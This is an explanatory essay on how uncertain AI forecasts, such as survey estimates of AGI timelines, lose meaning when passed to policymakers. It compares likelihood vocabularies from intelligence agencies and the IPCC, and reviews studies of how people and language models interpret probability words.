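# Communicating uncertain AI forecasts to policymakers and executives

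## What an AI forecast says and what can be lost in passing it on

An AI forecast is a statement about the future of artificial intelligence, such as the year in which machines will match people at some kind of work or the chance that they will cause a disaster. Researchers produce forecasts by surveying their colleagues, pooling the estimates of volunteers on forecasting platforms, or extrapolating from the growth of the computing power used to train AI systems. The forecasts then go to ministers, legislators, officials and company executives who have to make decisions. They are often shortened along the way, for example from a page of questions and answers to a sentence in a briefing, and then to a date.

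Over five years, forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive have shifted from around mid-century towards the near term, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. RAND says that language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and that human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

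### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that someone can act on has an event, a date, a probability, a spread, and any conditions that apply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026, includes all of these. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

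The survey asked experts how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in which year that would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

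Those years are conditional forecasts that apply only if the panel agrees before 2100. To get the overall chance of AGI by 2050, a reader has to multiply 0.80 by 0.50, which gives 0.40. For 2039, the calculation is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. These results are rough because both inputs are medians, and no single expert necessarily gave both. Still, the panel's headline year is 2050 even though its forecasts make it somewhat more likely than not that AGI will not have arrived by then.

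The table removes one part at a time, and each row keeps the earlier cuts.

| Part removed | The sentence that remains | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | The median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI, in the sense above, exists; if so, the middle estimate is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. | Nothing |
| Spread | There is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and if it comes the middle estimate is 2050. | The roughly one-in-five chance by 2039 |
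| Condition | The odds of AGI by 2050 are even. | The 20% chance that it does not come before 2100; the figure should be nearer 40% |
| Probability | Experts expect AGI in 2050. | Any sign that 2050 is a midpoint |
| Definition | Experts expect human-level AI in 2050. | The 90th-percentile test and the limit on cost |
| Date | Experts expect human-level AI. | Nearly everything a planner could use |

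Each cut looks like ordinary editing. The sentence becomes false, as opposed to thin, when the condition goes.

Of all the details that can be lost, the definition of what is being forecast can change the date most. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Most readers would think these mean nearly the same thing, but the median date was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found evidence that people had reported the tasks result far more widely than the occupations result. The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents asked for the probability by a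 fixed year gave later forecasts than those asked for the year matching a fixed probability, and Sarma and colleagues put such framing effects at ten to fifteen years.

Some forecasts are incomplete before anyone passes them on. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected public predictions by company leaders. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would "probably" come during Donald Trump's second term, which gives a date and a vague probability but no definition of AGI. Elon Musk gave a probability of about 100% that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, but nobody would know how to check whether that had happened. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did define his event (a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have) and gave a range, "maybe in the next five to 10 years", but no probability that it would happen within that range.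 It would be unfair to grade these public remarks as survey answers, but officials still hear them.

### One expert's doubt and a panel's disagreement

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Five say 2% and five say 40%. The median is halfway between the two middle answers, at 21%, and the average is also 21%. None of the experts believes that figure. The median can also change sharply when one expert changes their answer. If one switches from 2% to 40%, the median rises to 40%, while the average rises only to 24.8%. If one switches from 40% to 2% instead, the median falls to 2%.

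A panel of ten people who all say 21% can produce the same headline figure as a panel split into two camps, but a minister should treat the two results quite differently. Consulting an eleventh expert adds little when all ten agree. With the split panel, it is useful to ask what the two camps disagree about and whether anyone could find out who is right.

Disagreement between experts is separate from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert who answers "2050, but 2035 or 2080 would not surprise me" is unsure, even if every colleague gives the same answer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts. They asked each person for a median and for values on either side of it, then pooled the answers into one distribution per question. Across the questions that allowed this, experts'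 own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between them for 51%. The exact split depends on assumptions about the shape of each person's distribution, but neither part is small.

The answers to one of their questions resemble the toy panel's. Asked for the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040, the experts gave a median of 60%. A quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Optimists and doubters don't seem to divide by profession, so an official probably can't adjust for where a forecaster works. Comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 cases, not far above what chance would produce.

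Adamczewski found a sharper split in the 2023 survey. On the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one. The question about tasks showed no such split. He advises against giving the median year alone and recommends stating at least two points on the distribution, together with the range of opinion. Combining both questions, he would report a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and add that the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. He took the median of the experts' curves where earlier analysts took the mean, which changes the numbers, and he acknowledges that this may be no improvement.

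### Likelihood, confidence and track record

A probability also leaves out how good the evidence behind it is. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) distinguish direct uncertainty, which a probability can express, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence. They explain the difference with a coin. You flip it, cover it, and put the chance of heads at one half. Then you begin to suspect that the person who gave you the coin is a trickster and that it may have two heads. You now doubt your model of the coin, and they note that this doubt does not reduce easily to a number.

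Forecasters distinguish likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from analytic confidence, which is how good the evidence for that judgement is. A weather office's 30% chance of rain rests on a long record of checked forecasts, while an AI researcher's 30% chance of some capability by 2035 may rest on a trend line and a hunch. Low confidence means that the estimate could move a long way in either direction when better evidence comes in, not that the event is unlikely. Likelihood scales, the official lists that tie words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, cover only likelihood. The evidence for AGI forecasts is thin. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no set of resolved forecasts to check itself against and that its influential models have had little independent testing.

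Forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Communicating Uncertainty* (Fischhoff, 2012) reports that American weather forecasters are well calibrated: when they say 70%, it rains about 70% of the time. The foreign-policy experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years were generally overconfident. Calibration can't be judged from a single event, because any probability other than 0% or 100% is consistent with either outcome. A calibrated forecast can also be unhelpful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

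The Brier score captures both qualities in one number. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). On that one question:

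Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955  
Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible. But they cover only one question, and events that deserve a 2% probability happen one time in fifty. Judging a forecaster takes many resolved questions, and the AGI question above may stay open until 2100.

### Who decides, and what the two mistakes cost

Ministers decide how much money and staff to devote to a risk and whether to propose a law. Legislators vote on that law and decide whom it applies to and when it takes effect. Security officials choose which contingencies to plan for and what to monitor. A company's board or chief executive decides whether to train a model, release it or hold it back.

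These people need different things from a forecast. Fischhoff and Davis (2014), in *Communicating scientific uncertainty*, separate decisions that wait for a signal (whether to evacuate before a hurricane), choices among fixed options (which medical treatment is best) and situations where people are still creating their options. A security official watching for a dangerous capability is waiting for a signal. A board with a finished model mostly has fixed options, and a minister facing a new technology may have none ready. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the timeline would shift under a different investment or diplomatic policy, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance gives any of these decision-makers little idea whether a given action would change that chance.

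Two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose differently because the consequences of being wrong differ for them. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the probability of the threat is p, the precaution is worth taking on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. Spending £1 billion to prevent a £100 billion loss makes sense at any probability above 1%. If the loss is £10 billion, the threshold is 10%.

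If the threshold for taking the precaution is 1%, the split panel's estimates of 2% and 40% both support it, so the minister doesn't need to know which group is right. If the threshold is 10%, the two groups give opposite advice, and reporting the median of 21% would hide the disagreement.

The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company that delays a product over a false alarm immediately loses revenue and ground to competitors, while much of the damage from a missed threat would fall on outsiders. A board that counts only its own losses will therefore want a higher probability before it acts than a minister who answers for the whole population. Officials can also damage their reputations, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real threat. Perspectives in Health (2005), a magazine of the Pan American Health Organization, described health authorities preparing for a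 flu pandemic who feared being accused of frightening people needlessly and, later, of leaving them unprepared. Defence planners already prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI in the same way.

The arithmetic assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the probability needed to justify it doubles. The arithmetic also treats p as accurate, but a probability based on little evidence could be wrong by a factor of ten. If L is large enough, almost any precaution passes the test, including two that contradict each other. A small probability can justify action, but the case for acting has to include some reason to think it would help.

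### Why experts keep their uncertainty to themselves

Fischhoff argues that experts have a duty to inform decision-makers candidly about what they know and how sure they are of it. He gives four reasons why they hold back. Some think that a number would imply more precision than they have, or that the uncertainty is too obvious to mention. Others doubt that a lay audience could understand it. Some expect to be punished for candour because their organisations reward bravado or evasion. Others are willing but never learned how to express their uncertainty in a standard form.

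He answers that people who don't hear how firm the evidence is will guess, and that most people misread vague words more often than numbers. He also says decision-makers should explain what they are deciding, ask for probabilities and protect the experts who supply them. The evidence on the experts' fears is more mixed than he makes it sound. Van der Bles and colleagues reviewed the limited research and found that admitting uncertainty does not necessarily put audiences off, and that the effects vary between people and between formats.

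Fischhoff's own example dates from October 2005, when the H5N1 strain of avian flu was causing alarm. His team surveyed public health specialists and technology experts before a meeting called by the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant. They first asked for the probability that, within three years, H5N1 would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter, defined as passing through at least two generations of human infection. De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) report answers from 19 medical and 17 non-medical experts. The medical experts' median was about 15%, though in a later essay Fischhoff puts most of them around 10%, with a minority higher. The non-medical experts gave much higher probabilities. They were also far more hopeful about vaccines and antiviral drugs, but the two groups predicted similarly high casualties if the virus did spread.

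Fischhoff offers two explanations for the gap. The technology experts may have sided with the more worried doctors. More likely, he thinks, they saw how concerned the doctors were and inferred a high probability. He did not test this, and the samples were small, but the explanation is plausible. The doctors expected around 15% of those infected to die, so even a 10% chance was a serious concern. Their worry reflected both how likely the event was and how bad it would be, but listeners who never heard the number could take it as a sign of high probability alone. Listeners could make the same mistake when an AI researcher sounds frightened about a 5% risk.

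Fischhoff could not find a probability of a pandemic anywhere in the extensive press coverage of H5N1. No pandemic came, and officials who had seemed to imply a 70% chance of one looked alarmist. If a 10% forecast had been on the record, three years without a pandemic would have been the expected result.

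## Fixed vocabularies for likelihood: intelligence agencies and the climate panel

Giving the word "likely" an official meaning can stop people guessing what a forecaster means by it. American intelligence analysts first tried this after a misunderstanding over Yugoslavia. In March 1951 they sent senior officials a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of the country's intelligence agencies, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. The analysts could not tell what Moscow would decide, but they concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

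Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent's own figure was 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the chairman and his staff had assumed. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

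The analysts nevertheless used the phrase again two months later in *NIE 29/1* (1951), an update of the estimate. They wrote that events did not justify concluding that an attack would come in 1951, but repeated that an attack was "a serious possibility".

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first tried to fix how analysts used the word "possible". Kent wrote that any horse in a ten-horse race might possibly win, even one with three legs. The word means only that an event is neither certain nor impossible. He wanted analysts to reserve it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, as a signal to make contingency plans. He also wanted them never to modify it with "serious", "distinct" or "barely".

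For everything else they drew up a table of odds. They first assigned a number to each of eleven phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started with the numbers and defined five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5).

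Some colleagues pinned Kent's table to their office walls and others laughed at it. Kent called his main opponents "poets". They thought writing about the future could convey only a general impression, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Rank was also a problem, because nobody would tell a general chairing a meeting that his revision broke the rules. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, his colleague David Wark's survey of how people in intelligence used such phrases, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other phrases.

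### Three official scales

Intelligence agencies and the climate panel eventually adopted official likelihood scales. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, sets out their scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually known as ICD 203. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), described in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, took its current scale from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

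| US: ICD 203 | UK: PHIA yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
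| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The American standard has a second set of names for the same bands, such as "remote" and "highly improbable", and ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets. IPCC authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

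The American bands meet end to end, while the British ones have gaps between them. A British analyst who thinks the chance is exactly 50% has no word for it and has to choose a term for a higher or lower probability. The IPCC's bands are nested, so anything "virtually certain" is also "very likely" and "likely", and the IPCC treats the edges as fuzzy.

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast for AI and the Millennium Prize Problems was 60%. An American or British intelligence analyst would call that "likely". An IPCC author would write "about as likely as not", or perhaps "more likely than not", because the IPCC's "likely" starts at 66%. A minister who received both versions could reasonably conclude that the analyst and the IPCC disagreed.

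A 40% forecast, roughly what the institute's 2026 survey implied for AGI by 2050, is "unlikely" in American terms, "about as likely as not" in IPCC terms, and "a realistic possibility" in British terms. Kent would have disliked the British phrase because it attaches an adjective to "possibility", although the yardstick does define it numerically.

All three vocabularies are imprecise at very low probabilities, where many forecasts of AI catastrophe fall. The British scale uses "remote chance" for both one chance in a thousand and one in twenty-five. If a precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above 1%, a policymaker given only that term can't tell whether to take it. The American scale stops at 1% and has no term for anything lower. The IPCC has a band for 0–1%, but it covers both one chance in 200 and one in a million.

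The international scientific reports on AI safety use no such scale, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies the yardstick to AI. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged it "unlikely" that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks would be developed in the period to 2027, which on the yardstick means a chance of roughly 25–35%. A reader who takes "unlikely" in its everyday sense might leave such attacks out of a plan, though events correctly given that label should happen about three times in ten.

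An official scale defines the probability terms but leaves the wording of the event to the drafter. The NCSC's analysts used "almost certainly" in five of their six key judgements, but they often described the event loosely, for instance that AI would go on making parts of cyber intrusion "more effective and efficient". They also left "advanced" undefined in the forecast about automated attacks, so two people could look at the same incident in 2027 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

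### A separate scale for the evidence

The IPCC has a second scale, for analytic confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell author teams to rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate agreement among experts and studies as "low", "medium" or "high". The team then combines the two ratings, without a formula, into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence rises with better evidence and wider agreement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to read it as a probability.

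IPCC authors use the likelihood scale when they can put a probability on an event or a range of outcomes using statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. They should also have high or very high confidence in the finding, but need not state the confidence level. When they cannot assign a probability, they give only a confidence level or only the ratings for evidence and agreement.

Under these rules, the 60% forecast would be hard to publish. A likelihood can be based on a survey of experts, but the evidence is thin and the experts' answers varied widely, so an author team would be unlikely to claim high confidence. The team would probably report limited evidence and low agreement and leave out the likelihood term. That would be honest about the state of knowledge, but an official who has to compare a probability with a cost would not have the probability.

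American and British analysts can give a likelihood even when the evidence is weak, and they rate the evidence separately. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. An accompanying statement explains what remains uncertain and how analysts might reduce that uncertainty. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could easily take "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is improbable.

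Even specialists blur confidence and likelihood. For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors from several disciplines. They gave wider probability intervals for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence", though the guidance gives each term a single range. *Confident, likely, or both* covers three IPCC special reports and notes earlier criticism that authors had applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. The IPCC had not revised the framework since 2010.

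American analysts have had a more basic difficulty, because ICD 203 never defined its confidence levels. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains the analysts, points this out and discusses whether the agencies should use the levels at all. In *Medium confusion*, written for the research network Future Earth, a critic objected that "medium confidence" at the end of a general statement adds little more than "we think that".

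### What readers take the words to mean

The best experiments on how people read official scales come from climate science and intelligence. No comparable test has used AI forecasts.

For *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked 25 samples of lay people, in 24 countries and 17 languages, what probability IPCC sentences conveyed. People read the terms as less extreme than the scientists intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the word, the answers moved closer to the official meaning and people told the terms apart better. The pattern held across the samples and languages.

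Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested whether it matters where the numbers appear. For *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), they recruited 924 people online and showed them statements that used the ICD 203 terms. One group saw the range in brackets within the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A second could click to open the full table, a third could hover over the word for guidance, and a control group had none. Only the brackets helped much. On average, 66% of the bracket group's interpretations matched the standard, against 32% in the control group.

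So putting the scale somewhere in the document is not enough. The NCSC's assessment has the yardstick near the front and no numbers in the judgements, so it is closer to the formats that failed than to the one that worked. Even when the official band was printed in brackets within the sentence, about a third of interpretations fell outside it.

In a smaller, more recent study, *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) asked 149 people in Britain to put a number on each of five IPCC terms, and the answers show how much individual readings vary.

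| IPCC term | Official range | Average answer | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 10% | 0% and 95% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 27% | 0% and 80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 47% | 2% and 100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 69% | 25% and 100% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 92% | 20% and 100% |

People who misread the question or did not care may have given the extreme answers, but a few such people can't explain the median answer for "exceptionally unlikely", which was 5%, five times the top of the official band. If a climate scientist uses the phrase for a 0.5% risk, the typical reader will think the risk is ten times larger.

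How people interpret a likelihood phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was common or when its consequences were serious. They judged "possible" deafness more probable than "possible" insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. A global human-made catastrophe is both rare and extremely serious, so the two effects would oppose each other, and it would take an experiment to find out which is stronger.

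### What rounding costs

Replacing numbers with words also discards information the forecaster had. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a large tournament on world politics. Rounding the forecasts into the bands that common phrases cover, including the ICD 203 bands, consistently made them less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

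The arithmetic of the Brier score explains why. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Even a perfect forecaster would incur the first term on the right, because the event is uncertain. The second term penalizes stating the wrong probability. On the American scale, forecasts of 22% and 44% both become "unlikely", a band whose midpoint is 32.5%. If the 22% forecast was correct and the reader assumes the midpoint, the penalty is 0.105², or 0.011, which makes the unavoidable score of 0.172 about 6% worse. The reader also can't tell that the second event was twice as probable as the first.

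A vocabulary with fewer likelihood terms loses more precision. If forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and analysts round each one to the middle of one of k equal bands, the average forecast moves by 25/k percentage points. That is 3.6 points with seven bands and 6.25 with four. The seven American bands are unequal, which raises the average shift to about 4.7 points.

A former American analyst proposes cutting the likelihood scale to four levels in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*. He argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that analysts would use a simpler scale more often. He has written and edited thousands of assessments and says that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework.

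His second point is stronger than his first. The five-point objection is fair for the two narrow bands at the ends, but "likely" is 25 points wide, and the tournament data suggest that forecasters can be more precise than that. If analysts ignore the seven bands, though, those bands preserve no accuracy in practice, and a four-band scale that people use might convey more.

It is uncertain how far the tournament result applies to AI. The forecasters answered questions that were resolved fairly soon, so they could learn how often events they rated at 60% actually happened. Someone who gives a 22% chance of AGI by 2040 has had no such practice. The second digit may therefore carry no information, and rounding the figure to "unlikely" may lose very little.

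### How the wording steers a decision

Bodenberger and Thommes then tested whether the form of a forecast changes what people do. They showed 200 participants a series of urns, each holding ten lottery tickets worth either £2 or nothing. They gave the chance of winning as a number to 51 participants and as an IPCC term to the other 149. Everyone drew a ticket from each urn and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The computer then made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than that price, so people did best by stating what the ticket was worth to them.

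People asked for less money when a likelihood was given in words instead of as a percentage. They asked for 14 pence less for "about as likely as not" than for 50%, and 23 pence less for "likely" than for 75%. The analysis included only people who had read the phrase roughly as intended, so misreading does not explain the gap. The researchers attribute it to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. Someone who guesses that "likely" means 75% still doesn't know whether the guess is right.

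The evidence is suggestive but modest. Among all participants, the differences in price were significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. The words also didn't always worsen judgement. The ticket with an even chance was worth 100 pence on average. People given the number asked for 120 pence and people given the words asked for 109, which was closer to its value. For the 75% ticket, worth 150 pence, people given the number asked for 154 and people given the words asked for 140, which was further from its value. The prizes were also small. Earlier research suggests that people may dislike ambiguity only when they stand to gain something and the chances are moderate or high, so the results can't be used to predict what a minister would do about a threat that advisers call "likely".

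A phrase can also point towards an event or away from it, which psychologists call directionality. "There is a small chance that the system will fail" and "The system is unlikely to fail" could both stand for 10%, but the first draws attention to the failure and leads naturally to a discussion of how to prepare for it, while the second makes it natural to move on to another subject. Bodenberger and Thommes cite work by Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun in which people treated even low percentages as pointing towards the event. Replacing "unlikely" with "10%" may therefore make a risk feel more real, even if the writer doesn't intend it.

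On the British yardstick, an event at 15% is "highly unlikely", while one at 4% has a "remote chance". The second phrase is more affirmative, even though the event is less probable, because it refers to the chance that the event will happen. Kent addressed this problem by giving the probability both for and against. He told readers that "unlikely" meant odds of about three to one against, and that a "critically important" way of putting the same thing was a one-in-four chance that the event would happen. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly advise IPCC authors to consider giving the chance of dying along with the chance of surviving.

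### Why agencies keep the words

The UK government says its analysts avoid numbers such as 55% because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and readers might think them more precise than they are. Kent gave a similar reason for abandoning his eleven-level table. The worry is reasonable, but a range such as "55–75%" or a rounded figure largely addresses it. Ulmer and colleagues report that people generally take multiples of five as approximations and a number like 52 as exact. A forecaster who says "about 60%" is therefore unlikely to seem very precise, and can describe the evidence with a separate confidence rating.

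People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them in numbers, which researchers call the communication mode preference paradox. But Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in medicine and intelligence analysis, where mistakes have serious consequences, in which speakers tended to prefer numbers.

Analysts are also reluctant to use numbers because vague language protects them when a forecast goes wrong. Speakers who hedge keep more of their audience's trust after an error than speakers who sound sure. But vagueness can also hurt an analyst whose forecast was sound, as happened with the avian flu warnings of 2005. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines, but the present US standard still requires analysts to express likelihood in words.

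The poets' best argument was that many readers want only the general idea, and a writer who tries hard to be exact may fail to reach them at all. Kent deplored this but accepted that it was true. In Wintle's experiment, a third of interpretations fell outside the intended range even when the sentence included it, which suggests he was right about some readers. That is a poor reason to withhold the range from the others. Putting the range in brackets after the word serves both groups and adds only a few characters.

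### Language models as translators

Language models are increasingly another intermediary between forecasters and officials. A model drafting a briefing may turn a forecaster's number into a word, and a second model summarising the briefing may turn the word back into a number. Two teams tested these steps in 2026.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on eleven terms, from "impossible" to "certain", ten times each. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people do and largely agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the terms in between, the models tended to give higher numbers than people. The largest gap was on "possible", which the models put at 51% on average and people at 37%. The human average combines two different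 readings, since some people take "possible" to mean nearly zero and others nearly 50%.

The team then tested translation in both directions. They gave a model a random percentage, asked for a word to express it, and in a fresh query asked the same model what number that word meant. The answer differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 26 to 28 for four smaller models. Always answering 50% would have given an average error of 25 points.

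Asking a model to explain its answers usually made them more consistent, but sometimes led to errors. In at least one trial, a small model reversed the scale while explaining what "impossible" meant and answered 90%. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, was asked about "almost certain" and instead estimated the probability that anyone would type the text of the prompt.

Petridis and colleagues infer that people will underestimate the likelihoods that models express in words. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and readers take the word to mean a lower figure, they will think the risk is smaller than the model's estimate. That is plausible, but Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) found the opposite error in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models simulated predictions, each a list of 100 probabilities, and asked them to choose the best of the seven main IPCC terms for each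 prediction. Every model tended to overstate the likelihood, judged against the published range for each term.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem. The IPCC's "likely" covers 66% to 100%, so its midpoint is 83%, whereas people in Bodenberger and Thommes's study read the word as about 69%. A model that uses "likely" in its everyday sense, for a 65% forecast, will seem to exaggerate by the IPCC's standard. The models also differed, since most of the nine were small. GPT-5.4, the strongest of them, used the scale almost as an expert would, moving to a stronger term as the probability rose. Its choices fell an average of 8 points from the midpoints of the published ranges, compared with 24 to 41 points for seven of the others.

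None of the nine models did well with the second kind of uncertainty, which is how certain the prediction itself is. Asked to rate this on a seven-step scale from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain", the models kept choosing "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the data looked like. On a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the words tracked the underlying uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and 0.37 for certainty. A different definition of certainty raised the second figure to 0.57. Giving the models the summary statistics directly did not help, so the difficulty was probably in choosing the words.

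These tests leave out a complication in real documents, where a model's own beliefs can affect how it interprets a phrase. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model gave the same phrase a higher number in a statement it believed than in one it doubted. People do this too, but much less. A model asked to summarise an agency's judgement that some AI capability is "unlikely" by 2030 might therefore report a figure that partly reflects its own view of the capability.

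The former analyst in The Cipher Brief recommends that analysts ask a language model for a probability and compare it with their own. He gave ChatGPT his four-band scale and asked about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine. The response was "Possible (30–50%)", which would become unclear if an editor removed the numbers.

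## How senior officials read probabilities: the bin Laden raid and tests of security professionals

Giving a probability as a number makes clear what "likely" means, but the reader still has to know what to do with it. In the spring of 2011, Barack Obama's advisers gave him many numerical estimates as he decided whether to send special forces into a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Officials had held roughly 40 intelligence reviews on the question, but much of the evidence still fitted other explanations, such as the occupant being a drug dealer or some other rich man who kept to himself.

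In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2013), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser used journalists' books to reconstruct the debate over whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. At a meeting in March 2011, the CIA officer leading the search put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, though some went as low as 40% or even 30%. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team", a group of analysts assigned to challenge the case that he was there.

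Obama reportedly complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion". He summed up the odds as fifty-fifty and later ordered the raid, which found bin Laden at the compound.

### What the average would have been

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that anyone who has to act on such a spread can reduce it to one number. They explain this with urns. One urn holds 100 marbles, 40 of them red, and another holds 100 marbles, 80 of them red. You win a prize if you draw a red marble, but you can't tell which urn is which. Your chance of winning is:

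½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60

If you act as though the chance were lower, you are treating the worse urn as more likely, which contradicts your belief that you can't tell the urns apart.

Advisers' estimates work in the same way if they are equally credible. Friedman and Zeckhauser take four of the reported figures:

(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 68.75, or about 69%

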